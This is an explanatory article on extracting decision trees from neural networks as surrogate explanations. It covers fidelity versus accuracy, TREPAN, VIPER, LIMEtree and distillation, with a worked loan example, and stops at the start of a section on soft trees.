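# Decision trees as explanations of deep neural networks

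## Decision trees, surrogates and what it means to collapse a tree

A deep neural network is a computer model that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an answer. Networks can be very accurate, but their answers come without a readable explanation. One way to explain a network is to describe it with a decision tree, a model that reaches an answer through a series of questions, where each question depends on the replies to earlier ones. Researchers have built trees from networks since the 1990s. A tree that follows a network closely may be too large to read, and collapsing it means hiding or removing some of its parts.

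### What a network computes

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, or features: income, age, the brightness of a pixel. Layers of small calculating units (also called neurons) then transform the list. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one by zero. If x is the input, W the table of weights and b the list of constants, one layer computes

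h = max(0, Wx + b)

and the next layer does the same with h in place of x. "Deep" means that there are several such layers. The last one produces a score, and for a yes-or-no decision the program compares the score with a threshold. Training consists of adjusting the weights, a little at a time, until the scores fit the examples.

Anyone who has the weights can redo these calculations. But even a small network, with 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units, has 5,569 weights and constants, and nobody chose any of their values for a reason. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns, not what it learns.

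Looking for the meaning of single neurons afterwards gives odd results. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron near the output of ResNet50, an image classifier, that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes such mixtures to the network having more properties to represent than neurons, so that it spreads each property over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several properties. Some neurons do respond to only one thing, but a bank could not justify a decision to an applicant by citing a weight of 0.83 between two neurons that each respond to unrelated things.

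Frosst and Hinton's *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* starts from the difficulty of explaining why a neural network gives a particular answer. The explanation would be much easier if the network's knowledge were expressed as a hierarchy of decisions.

### A tree for 1,000 loan applicants

In an invented example, a bank's network approves or refuses 1,000 loan applicants, and an analyst builds a small decision tree to imitate it. The first question, at the root of the tree, separates the 400 applicants whose debt ratio (the share of income spent on repaying debts) is above 40% from the other 600. Both groups then get a question about missed payments, and some of the high-debt group get another about income.

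| Replies on the way down | Tree's answer | Applicants | Network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio above 40%, payments missed | Refuse | 250 | 240 |
| Debt ratio above 40%, none missed, income above 50,000 | Approve | 60 | 48 |
| Debt ratio above 40%, none missed, income not above 50,000 | Refuse | 90 | 81 |
| Debt ratio not above 40%, payments missed | Refuse | 100 | 70 |
| Debt ratio not above 40%, none missed | Approve | 500 | 485 |

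Each question is a split, and each end point is a leaf, which corresponds to one row of the table. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions between the root and a leaf, which is three here. Income matters only for applicants with high debt and a clean payment record. In *Decision trees*, Molnar gives such interactions between features as a reason to use trees, since ordinary linear models fail on them.

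A path from the root to a leaf also works as a rule. *ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) explains a tree's answer with the rule for the path that the input follows. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 45%, no missed payments and an income of 38,000, the rule is that the tree refuses applicants with high debt, a clean record and an income of 50,000 or less. The rule also shows the applicant that an income above 50,000 would change the tree's answer. It may not change the network's, since the network refuses 12 of the 60 applicants who already meet this condition.

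The loan tree is a surrogate tree, which means it was trained to imitate the outputs of a network. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes training the simpler model with the network's own predictions as labels. This training doesn't take into account whether an applicant would really have repaid the loan.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree gives the same answer as the network. In the loan example, the two agree on 240 + 48 + 81 + 70 + 485 = 924 applicants out of 1,000, so the fidelity is 92.4%. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the correct answer. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes fidelity as a kind of accuracy score with the network's output in place of the truth. But we can't work out the tree's accuracy from its fidelity alone.

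To see how wide, suppose the bank knew the right decision for all 1,000 people and the network was right about 880 of them. The tree and the network disagree on 76 applicants. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right each time they disagree. If the network is right in all 76 cases, the tree is right about 880 − 76 = 804 applicants. If the network is wrong in all 76, the tree is right about 880 + 76 = 956. So the tree could be much less or much more accurate than the network with the same fidelity.

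A tree's agreement with its network and its accuracy also differ in real measurements. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik reported both for trees they extracted from networks on four tasks. On a heart-disease task, the tree agreed with the network in 94.1% of test cases and was correct in 81.8%, while the network was correct in 84.5%. On a DNA task, the tree was correct more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%).

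Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, explains why an extracted tree cannot always have both accuracy and fidelity. When the network gets a case wrong, a tree that copies the error loses accuracy, and a tree that gives the correct answer loses fidelity. Zhou recommends leaving fidelity out of the evaluation if the goal is an accurate, readable model to replace the network, and leaving accuracy out if the goal is to understand the network. In the second case, a tree that is more accurate than the network is unwelcome, because it does not describe the network at the points where it improves on it. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which extracts trees from language models to look for gender bias, likewise ranks fidelity above accuracy for this purpose. That seems right, because an auditor looking for a network's faults needs a tree that reproduces them.

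High fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate has kept what made the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. This surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, where R² is the share of variation a model accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. Against the real costs, the surrogate scored 0.67, the network 0.87, and a linear model trained directly on the data 0.78. The surrogate reproduced most of what the network computed but missed the part that made the network better than a simple model. These figures are for linear surrogates and do not carry over to trees, but the same caution applies.

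### Folding, pruning and cleaning

"Collapsing" covers three operations with quite different consequences.

Folding a node hides the branches below it on the screen but keeps them in the tree, and the reader can reopen them. If the analyst folds the loan tree at "debt ratio above 40%", the reader sees a single box for 400 applicants. The tree's decisions don't change, but the reader may wrongly conclude that it treats all 400 alike, when it refuses 340 and approves 60.

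Pruning permanently deletes branches. The analyst might replace the question about income with "refuse", which turns 60 approvals into refusals and reduces fidelity somewhat. Tree-builders prune routinely, and not only to make trees easier to read. *Decision trees fundamentals* points out that a program that stops growing a tree early may reject a split that looks useless but would have made a valuable one possible further down. Many programs therefore grow a large tree first and then cut it back.

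Cleaning deletes only branches that no input can reach or that don't affect the answer. Suppose that, for applicants whose debt ratio is not above 40%, the program had added the question "Is the debt ratio above 55%?" None of them could reply yes. Or suppose it had added a question whose two replies both lead to "refuse". The analyst can delete either question without changing the answer for any possible applicant, not just for these 1,000. Deleting a branch that none of the 1,000 reached but another applicant might reach is pruning, even if the measured fidelity does not change.

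So of the three only pruning can change what the tree answers, and it usually does.

### Stepping through a model

People often call decision trees interpretable, but Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word had no agreed meaning and proposed several narrower ones. The most useful for trees is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can use its parameters to work through every calculation from input to answer in reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the loan tree but not for the network of 5,569 numbers, although each of the network's steps is only school arithmetic.

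Lipton noted that, for trees, this notion can refer either to the time it takes to follow a single case to its leaf or to the size of the whole model, and that the two grow at very different rates. A tree of depth 3 has at most 7 questions, and one of depth 10 can have 1,023, but no applicant answers more than ten of them. The larger tree could therefore be good enough for an applicant who wants to understand one refusal, but not for a regulator who wants to understand what the bank does in general. Lipton concluded that trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact network.

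In practice, builders keep trees simulatable by capping their depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does for its standard decision trees. The cap can be as low as 2, which is the default maximum depth in a surrogate-tree tool for the R programming language, according to R Documentation's *TreeSurrogate*. The loan tree would exceed that limit.

Besides size, interpretability depends on what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each part of a model to have an intuitive meaning, as a node does when it stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A tree that tests whether pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.6 may be short enough to step through and still be meaningless to its reader.

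A person who steps through a surrogate such as the loan tree is simulating the surrogate, not the network. The tree gives the same answer as the network for 924 of 1,000 applicants, but it doesn't show which 76 get a different one.

### What to settle before building

The builder must first decide what the tree should describe. It can describe the network's outputs alone, in which case the builder treats the network as a closed box and only collects its answers. Zhou distinguishes this approach from methods that derive rules from the network's individual units and combine them. The tree can also test features inside the network. Zhang (2019) does this for image networks in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, after first making the features in the middle layers distinct enough to associate with concepts. Or the tree can reproduce the network's exact computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning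 through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) sharply distinguishes surrogates that approximate a model from those that must give the identical answer on every input in the domain. Its example of the second kind comes from Vidal and Schiffer, who compile a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) into one tree that gives exactly the same answers.

Surrogates also differ in scope. A global surrogate covers all inputs, while a local one covers only the neighbourhood of a single input, such as applicants similar to the one who is complaining. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can miss regions where the network behaves differently, and asks builders of local surrogates to report how they defined the neighbourhood. A narrow scope makes the network easier to imitate, but a local tree may still imitate it poorly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision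 Trees* (2026) fitted ordinary trees around single inputs and found that their fidelity levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. The paper attributes this to ordinary splits cutting along one feature at a time, while the network's boundaries curve.

Then there is the reader. A refused applicant needs one short path and some way of contesting it. A developer hunting for a fault may put up with a large tree if it shows where the fault lies. These needs set the exchange rate between fidelity and size, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* expresses as a sum of a faithfulness term and a weighted simplicity term. For a tree, one version is to make

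(1 − fidelity) + λ × (number of leaves)

as small as possible, where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ at 0.01 the loan tree scores 0.076 + 0.05 = 0.126. A rival with 20 leaves and 97% fidelity scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23 and loses. Lower λ to 0.001 and the rival wins, by 0.05 to 0.081. The formula cannot supply λ, and the number of leaves is only a stand-in for comprehensibility, which is how well people can use the tree to answer questions about the model. Craven and Shavlik, who counted nodes and symbols, conceded that they did so because comprehensibility itself is hard to measure.

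### Same answers, different process

Now suppose that the bank's network doesn't use missed payments and relies instead on how often an applicant's account was overdrawn. People who miss payments also tend to be overdrawn, so splitting applicants by missed payments, as the tree does, still sorts them much as the network does. The table could be the same, including the 92.4%. But if an applicant has a mistakenly recorded missed payment removed, the tree's prediction changes while the network's stays the same.

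Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the news organisation ProPublica drew an unsafe conclusion from a surrogate for COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could match the scores by using race even if COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Nobody outside the company could check whether COMPAS used race directly, and the linear model alone could not show that it did.

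A better match doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019) points out that when features are correlated, an explanation can reach high fidelity using entirely different features from the network's, and that even an explanation with perfect fidelity may hide the network's faults. This is possible because builders measure fidelity on a sample of cases. If everyone in the sample with missed payments also has overdrafts, measuring agreement on that sample can't show which of the two features the network uses.

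How often this happens between trees and networks is hard to say, but there are figures for language models used as surrogates for one another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions. It measured how well one model's confidence in its answers predicted another's, and how well the models agreed on the effect of deleting a sentence from the prompt. The median R² was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the deletions, and models that agreed on an answer often responded differently to the deletions. The gap is partly an artefact of easy agreement on the answers. It narrowed when the comparison took the correct answer into account, and reversed when both models had answered correctly.

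As the deletion test suggests, the analyst at the bank could change only the entry for missed payments in an application and run the network again. If the output never changes, however many applications the analyst tries, the tree splits on a feature that the network does not use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists related checks, such as comparing the features that most affect each model's output.

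Such checks test which inputs the network relies on, but not how it gets from those inputs to an answer. Even a tree that agrees with the network on every possible input may reach its answers differently, just as two people can both multiply 12 by 15 and get 180, one by adding 12 fifteen times and the other by halving 12, doubling 15 and multiplying 6 by 30. Rudin suggests calling this kind of approximation a "summary of predictions" rather than an explanation. That term fits the loan tree, because the evidence for the tree is that its predictions matched the network's in 924 cases.

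## Extracting a tree by questioning the network

The simplest way to build a surrogate tree uses nothing from the network except its outputs. The analyst runs the network on a set of inputs, usually its training examples, and records each output. A standard tree-building program, such as CART or C4.5, then grows a tree from these input-output pairs. It tries the possible questions at the root, keeps the one that best separates the network's approvals from its refusals, and repeats the search in each of the two resulting groups until a group is uniform or too small to divide.

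The groups shrink quickly. In the loan example, all 1,000 applicants help determine the question about debt ratio, but only 400 help determine the question about missed payments that follows a high debt ratio, and only 150 the question about income. In an evenly balanced tree of depth 10, the lowest questions would have about two applicants each, so they would reflect accidents of the sample more than the network's behavior.

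When a tree learns from ordinary data, extra cases are hard to obtain because someone has to find out the correct answer to each one. For a loan, that means waiting to see whether the applicant repays it. When the tree learns from a network, the analyst can get an answer for a new case by running the network. The analyst can therefore invent applicants wherever the tree has too few, although it is hard to decide which ones to invent.

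### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik implemented this idea in a program called TREPAN. Craven (1996) describes the program in more detail in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* and gives its name a second meaning, "trees parroting networks".

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers. It starts with a tree of a single leaf and keeps a list of the leaves that can still be split. In each round it takes one leaf from the list, chooses a question to split it, and adds the two new leaves to the list.

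Before choosing each question, TREPAN counts the training examples that reach the leaf and generates more if there are fewer than a set minimum, which was 1,000 in the 1995 experiments. For the loan tree's leaf with 60 applicants, it would generate another 940. All of them must have a debt ratio above 40%, no missed payments and an income above 50,000, since no other applicants would reach that leaf. The program fills in the other features, such as age or length of employment, at random, based on how often each value occurs in the training data. The network then labels the generated applicants, and they count as much as the real ones.

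TREPAN opens the leaves in order of a score:

reach × (1 − fidelity)

A leaf's reach is the share of all cases that arrive at it, and its fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on those cases. The scores for the loan tree are as follows.

| Leaf | Reach | 1 − fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, payments missed | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| High debt, none missed, higher income | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
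| High debt, none missed, lower income | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Lower debt, payments missed | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Lower debt, none missed | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

Each score is one leaf's part of the total error, and the scores add up to 0.076, the share of applicants on whom the tree and the network disagree. TREPAN would start with the 100 applicants who have lower debt and missed payments. A perfect set of further questions there would raise the tree's fidelity from 92.4% to 95.4%. The actual gain may be much smaller, because the 30 people in this group whom the network approves may have nothing simple in common.

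TREPAN's questions can be more complicated than those in an ordinary tree. It uses m-of-n splits, which test whether at least m out of n conditions hold. For example, a split might test whether a person meets at least two of three conditions: owning a home, having savings and having held a job for five years. A tree limited to one feature per question needs five questions to express the same thing. These splits suit networks because a unit that weights several yes-or-no inputs equally and compares the total with a threshold computes exactly such a split. To find a split, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as each addition better separates the network's answers. In recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), Craven found that a tree with one m-of-n question matched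 the network's answers more closely than much larger trees with single-feature questions.

Two rules stop the growth. The program closes a leaf for good when it is confident that nearly all inputs arriving there get the same answer from the network. If ε is the share of exceptions it tolerates and z expresses the confidence it requires, it needs

z² × (1 − ε) / ε

cases in a row with the same answer. With ε at 0.05 and 95% confidence (z = 1.645), that comes to 52. A single different answer among them keeps the leaf open. The other rule is a cap on the number of questions in the whole tree, which the user sets according to how large a tree a reader will accept. Craven and Shavlik set it at 15. At the end TREPAN cleans the tree by merging the leaves below any question whose replies all lead to the same answer.

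### Results from the 1990s

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. They compared its trees with those C4.5 grew from the correct answers rather than the network's.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 questions | TREPAN questions |
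|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters could have been due to chance. They also had fewer questions, partly because one TREPAN question can combine several conditions. If every condition counts separately, TREPAN's trees were larger than C4.5's on heart disease (20.8 against 17.5) and promoters (23.8 against 11.2), about the same size on voting, and much smaller only on protein coding (36 against 155).

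These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, so the figures don't predict how well a small tree would follow a modern network. The ablation tests in Craven's thesis, which removed one part of TREPAN at a time and measured fidelity on six tasks, are more relevant today. A version that grew the tree one whole level at a time did about as well as the original, which opened leaves in order of their score. The scoring rule did give finer control over size, since the user could stop after any question instead of only after a complete level.

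### Applicants who could not exist

TREPAN draws each feature from its own distribution, independently of the others. For the loan network, it could generate a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Both values are common among applicants, but they never occur together. The network still produces an answer, as it does for any list of numbers, but no training example constrained that answer. The tree then uses some of its questions to describe how the network treats people who could not exist.

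Craven knew of this flaw and partly fixed it. As the tree grows, TREPAN can re-estimate the distributions at a node using only the training examples that reach it. For instance, after a question that singles out applicants under 25, it would draw lengths of employment only from those applicants. It does this when a statistical test shows that the new distributions differ from those used higher up the tree. But in the ablation tests, the fix made almost no difference to fidelity on any of the six tasks.

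In these tests, fidelity also depended on the choice of inputs. When Craven removed the invented inputs and used only the training data, fidelity fell on three tasks and barely changed on two. On the sixth, which used telephone company data, it rose considerably. Craven thinks the invented cases were misleading there because many of the task's features depend on one another. Drawing inputs uniformly from all possible values was worse still. It lowered fidelity on three tasks, most of all on the telephone task, where the program refined the tree in regions with hardly any real data.

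So invented inputs are useful where real ones are scarce and the features are fairly independent, but they can do harm where features are closely linked. Craven also mentions using real cases whose correct answers nobody knows, which is often a better option. For example, a bank may have thousands of old applications that it can't use for training because it never granted the loans and can't tell who would have repaid. It can still use them to question the network, since this requires only the network's own answers.

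### A better model of the data

If there aren't enough real cases, the analyst can invent more plausible ones. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, kept TREPAN's practice of drawing new inputs at every leaf but changed how those inputs are generated. Their program describes the training data as a mixture of several clouds of points (Gaussian distributions), each with its own typical values. One cloud might consist of young applicants with short careers and another of older applicants with long ones. The program first picks a cloud, then picks each feature's value independently within it, so the 19-year-old with 30 years in a job becomes very rare.

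To draw inputs for a particular leaf, the program calculates how much of each cloud satisfies the conditions on the path to that leaf, chooses among the clouds in that proportion, and draws only values within the permitted ranges. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards the inputs that do not reach the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches it, collecting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws.

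The paper proves that, as the number of inputs per leaf grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build with unlimited inputs. More inputs therefore reduce sampling variation, but they don't guarantee that the tree matches the network well or correct a mixture that describes the data badly. In practice, the variation shrank slowly. The paper compares the questions at corresponding positions in ten trees extracted from the same model. Two trees shared on average 52% of their questions with a sample size of 2,000 and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for born-again trees. Even with the larger sample, about a third of the questions differed between extracted trees, which is a good reason not to read much into any single question.

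The gains in fidelity were modest. On three medical classification tasks with neural networks, the trees scored 0.007 to 0.033 higher than CART trees on F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1.

The most instructive result concerns a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. In the extracted tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low-risk if they also had one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year and received advice on lowering their risk. The researchers then checked the forest and the data directly and found the same pattern in both. Without that check, the pattern might have belonged only to the tree. (In a test with 46 graduate students, participants answered questions about the diabetes tree more accurately than questions about a shorter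 list of rules.)

### When there are no training data

TREPAN and model extraction both use the training data to learn what realistic inputs look like. An outside auditor may receive the network without that data, and might then make up inputs from scratch. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) show how this can fail, using a network that predicts whether credit-card clients in Taiwan will default. A tree grown on random inputs agreed with the network on 82.7% of those inputs but on only 25.3% of the real clients. Its first split separated clients who had made a past payment of more than 373,000 from the rest. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had made such a payment, and almost all the others ended up in a single leaf.

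This tree was unlucky. The same way of inventing inputs gave an average fidelity of 69.2% over ten attempts, and drawing every feature uniformly gave 74.8%. But an auditor without real data would see only the reassuring 82.7% and couldn't tell whether the tree was lucky or unlucky.

Marton and colleagues propose deriving the tree from the network's weights instead of questioning the network. Their I-Net (interpretation net) is a second network that takes those weights as input and outputs a decision tree. To train it, the researchers generate many artificial datasets, train a network on each, and collect the weights. For each set of weights, the I-Net outputs a tree, with a feature and a threshold for each question and a probability for each leaf. The training program compares the tree's answers with those of the corresponding network on that network's artificial data, and adjusts the I-Net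 to reduce the difference. Once trained, the I-Net can turn a new network's weights into a tree without any data.

On eight real datasets, the I-Net's trees had a mean fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best of three methods of generating inputs. The I-Net did best on six of the eight. On the heart-disease data it reached only 73.3%, while uniform random inputs gave 85.7%. On the credit-card data it reached 75.8%, barely better than uniform inputs.

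The I-Net still requires a guess about what real data look like, because someone has to choose the artificial datasets. When the researchers used an earlier, less varied method of generating them, mean fidelity fell from 86.2% to 50.7%. The tests were also small, with yes-or-no tasks of 9 to 23 features. The auditor needs the network's weights, which a company may guard as closely as its customer records.

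### Controllers that choose their own next input

Some networks play a game or control a machine instead of classifying cases. At each step, such a network receives the current state and chooses an action. The rule that links states to actions is a policy. Researchers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives rewards.

Craven applied TREPAN to a network of this kind, which decided whether an elevator should stop at a floor or continue. The tree had only four questions and chose the same action as the network in about 90% of states. Most of the disagreements did little harm because they occurred where the network rated the two actions as almost equally good. In other systems a single wrong action can end the game, but ordinary fidelity counts minor and serious disagreements equally.

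Extracting a tree from a controller raises another problem because a controller's next state depends on its last action, whereas applicants arrive at a bank whatever the tree decides. If the training data contain only states that the network reached, the tree has no examples of the situations that follow its own mistakes.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with both problems in a program called VIPER. In the first round the network plays, and the program grows a tree on the states and actions it records. In the next round the tree plays. The network labels every state that the tree reached with the action it would have taken there, the program adds these examples to the earlier ones, and it grows a new tree on the whole collection. After a fixed number of rounds it keeps the best tree. An older algorithm, DAGGER, already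 worked this way. VIPER adds a weight for each state s:

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward if the network continues as usual from s. Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a once and then continues as usual, and the minimum is the total for the worst action. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in s. States where no action loses much reward have a weight near zero and rarely appear in the training data, so the tree doesn't use questions on them.

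The paper justifies the weights with an example that is essentially a long corridor. The network's policy is to walk left and turn off at one particular spot, where it collects a reward. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network everywhere except at that spot, and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but reaches a reward nearly as large at the far end. The second policy therefore gets far better results despite its much lower fidelity.

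On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that played perfectly, as the network did, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of pixels. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. A tree with a single question was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

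A tree of 769 nodes has 384 questions, which is more than anyone can keep in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER. It accepts that one can always read off the rule behind an action, but says that people can't work through trees of that depth themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their level of performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the approach produces poor policies when no tree approximates the network well.

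VIPER was designed to let a computer verify the policy, and a computer can verify a tree with a few hundred questions. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in trials, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, ran the program again, and proved that the new tree never loses.

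The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the fault was in the tree. The proof also applies only to the tree. It is very useful to someone who installs the tree in place of the network, but for someone who keeps the network, it is almost no evidence about whether the network ever loses. VIPER's training rule also allows the tree to disagree with the network wherever mistakes do little harm, so even a tree with a perfect score may act differently from the network much of the time.

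### A tree for a single input

All the trees so far are global surrogates. To build a local one, the analyst runs the network on slight variations of a single input and fits a small model to the results. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) explains how it works for a picture. LIME cuts the picture into segments and makes many copies with different segments hidden. It runs the network on each copy and gives more weight to copies that differ less from the original. Then it fits a linear model, which gives each segment a number for how much it contributes to the network's answer.

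A linear model assumes that these contributions add up. In one of Sokol and Flach's examples, a network recognised an Eskimo dog with 83% confidence. LIME gave the two most important segments contributions of 0.4 and 0.3. With everything hidden except the first, the network was still 77% confident, and showing the second as well raised this only to 81%. The two segments largely duplicated each other, which a tree can express, unlike a sum, by testing for the second segment only when the first is missing.

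LIMEtree fits a tree in place of LIME's linear model. Each question in the tree is whether a certain image segment is visible, and each leaf gives the network's approximate confidence in several possible answers at once. LIME needs a separate model for each answer, and these models may be inconsistent with each other.

LIMEtree also guarantees full fidelity, and *LIMETREE* (2025), the later journal version, describes two forms of this guarantee. In the weaker form, the program takes each leaf of a finished tree, finds the copy of the picture that reaches it with the fewest segments hidden, runs the network on that copy and writes the result into the leaf. The tree then matches the network exactly on one copy per leaf. Suppose a picture has three segments and a leaf receives every copy in which segments 1 and 3 are hidden. The guarantee covers the copy that still shows segment 2, but not the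 one with all three hidden. This is enough for statements such as "if segments 1 and 3 were hidden, the network's confidence would fall to 20%", but not for every "what if" question.

The stronger form covers all copies and requires a complete tree with a separate leaf for each copy. Three segments need 8 leaves. The dog picture's 11 segments would need 2,048, making the tree little more than a table of the network's answers.

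Both forms assume that the network always gives the same output for the same input, and that each pattern of visible and hidden segments corresponds to exactly one picture. Text also meets the second condition, with words in place of segments. Tables of numbers such as loan applications do not, because the method first sorts values into ranges, so many different applicants share one pattern. Without the guarantee, the trees still matched the network's output more closely than LIME did once they reached about two thirds of their maximum depth. For 11 segments, that means a depth of seven or eight and possibly more than 100 leaves.

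Even the strongest guarantee covers only altered copies of a single picture, and the results depend on how the program alters them. The 77% above came from filling each hidden segment with its average colour. When Sokol and Flach filled the segments with black instead, the network's top two answers were other breeds of dog. A mostly black photograph is as unusual an input as a 19-year-old with 30 years in a job, and the tree will describe the network's output for it just as faithfully.

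A pilot study compared LIMEtree with LIME on eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning. The participants saw pictures with three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, and had to say how the presence of one object affected the network's confidence that another was there. They got 25% more of the questions right with LIMEtree than with LIME. But all of them rated LIME as easy or very easy to use, and LIMEtree as difficult or very difficult. *LIMETREE* suggests that they misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident about them. Eight people are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but they did worse with the explanations they found easier, which is a reason not to judge explanations by asking users whether they like them.

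*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* proposes another method, NDT-LIME, for tables of numbers. It fits an ordinary tree to the variations of one input, then rewrites the tree as a small neural network with one unit for each question and one for each leaf. A question in an ordinary tree has two outcomes, which the small network would represent as −1 and +1. NDT-LIME replaces the jump between them with a smooth curve, tanh(γu), where u is how far the value lies above the threshold and γ sets how steep the curve is. The program can then adjust all the questions together to match the original network better, much as it would train a soft tree.

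On all eight datasets in the paper, the adjusted trees matched the network better than ordinary ones. R² rose from 0.89 to 0.96 on California house prices, for example, and from 0.44 to 0.58 on handwritten digits. A linear model did better than either kind of tree on house prices in Ames, Iowa, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.71 for NDT-LIME. On the digits, the adjusted trees' repeated explanations of the same input also varied more than those from ordinary trees.

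The improvement makes the tree harder to read. With γ set to 1, as in the experiments, and a feature that runs from 0 to 1, a value 0.1 above the threshold produces an outcome of about 0.1 before the program adjusts the weights, where an ordinary question would produce 1. That is closer to "undecided" than to "yes", so the answer becomes a blend of many leaves. According to the paper, a reader can still trace a path from root to leaf, but the experiments did not test this with people. They also measured fidelity on the invented variations of each input, the same kind of measurement that gave the credit-card tree its score of 82.7%.

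## Training a soft tree on the network's probabilities

A network that classifies its inputs usually computes a probability for every possible answer. TREPAN and most of the other programs described so far use only the most probable answer. Suppose the bank's network gives one applicant a 51% probability of refusal and another 99%. Both get the label "refuse", although a slightly higher income might have been enough to get the first applicant accepted. A tree trained on the probabilities can take this difference into account.

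### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the name distillation to training a small model on the probabilities of a larger one. They point out that an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times higher than its probability of being a carrot. These probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other that the label "BMW" does not.

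Such small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues first make them larger. A network computes its probabilities from a score z for each answer, and they divide every score by a number T, the temperature:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 1 for carrot, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 99.74%, 0.25% and 0.01%. A temperature of 5 gives 68%, 21% and 11%. The order stays the same, but the second and third probabilities are now large enough for the small model to learn from.

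In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits. After they corrected one constant, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

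Trees stand to gain from this extra information because their lower questions have so few examples to learn from.

### How the soft tree works

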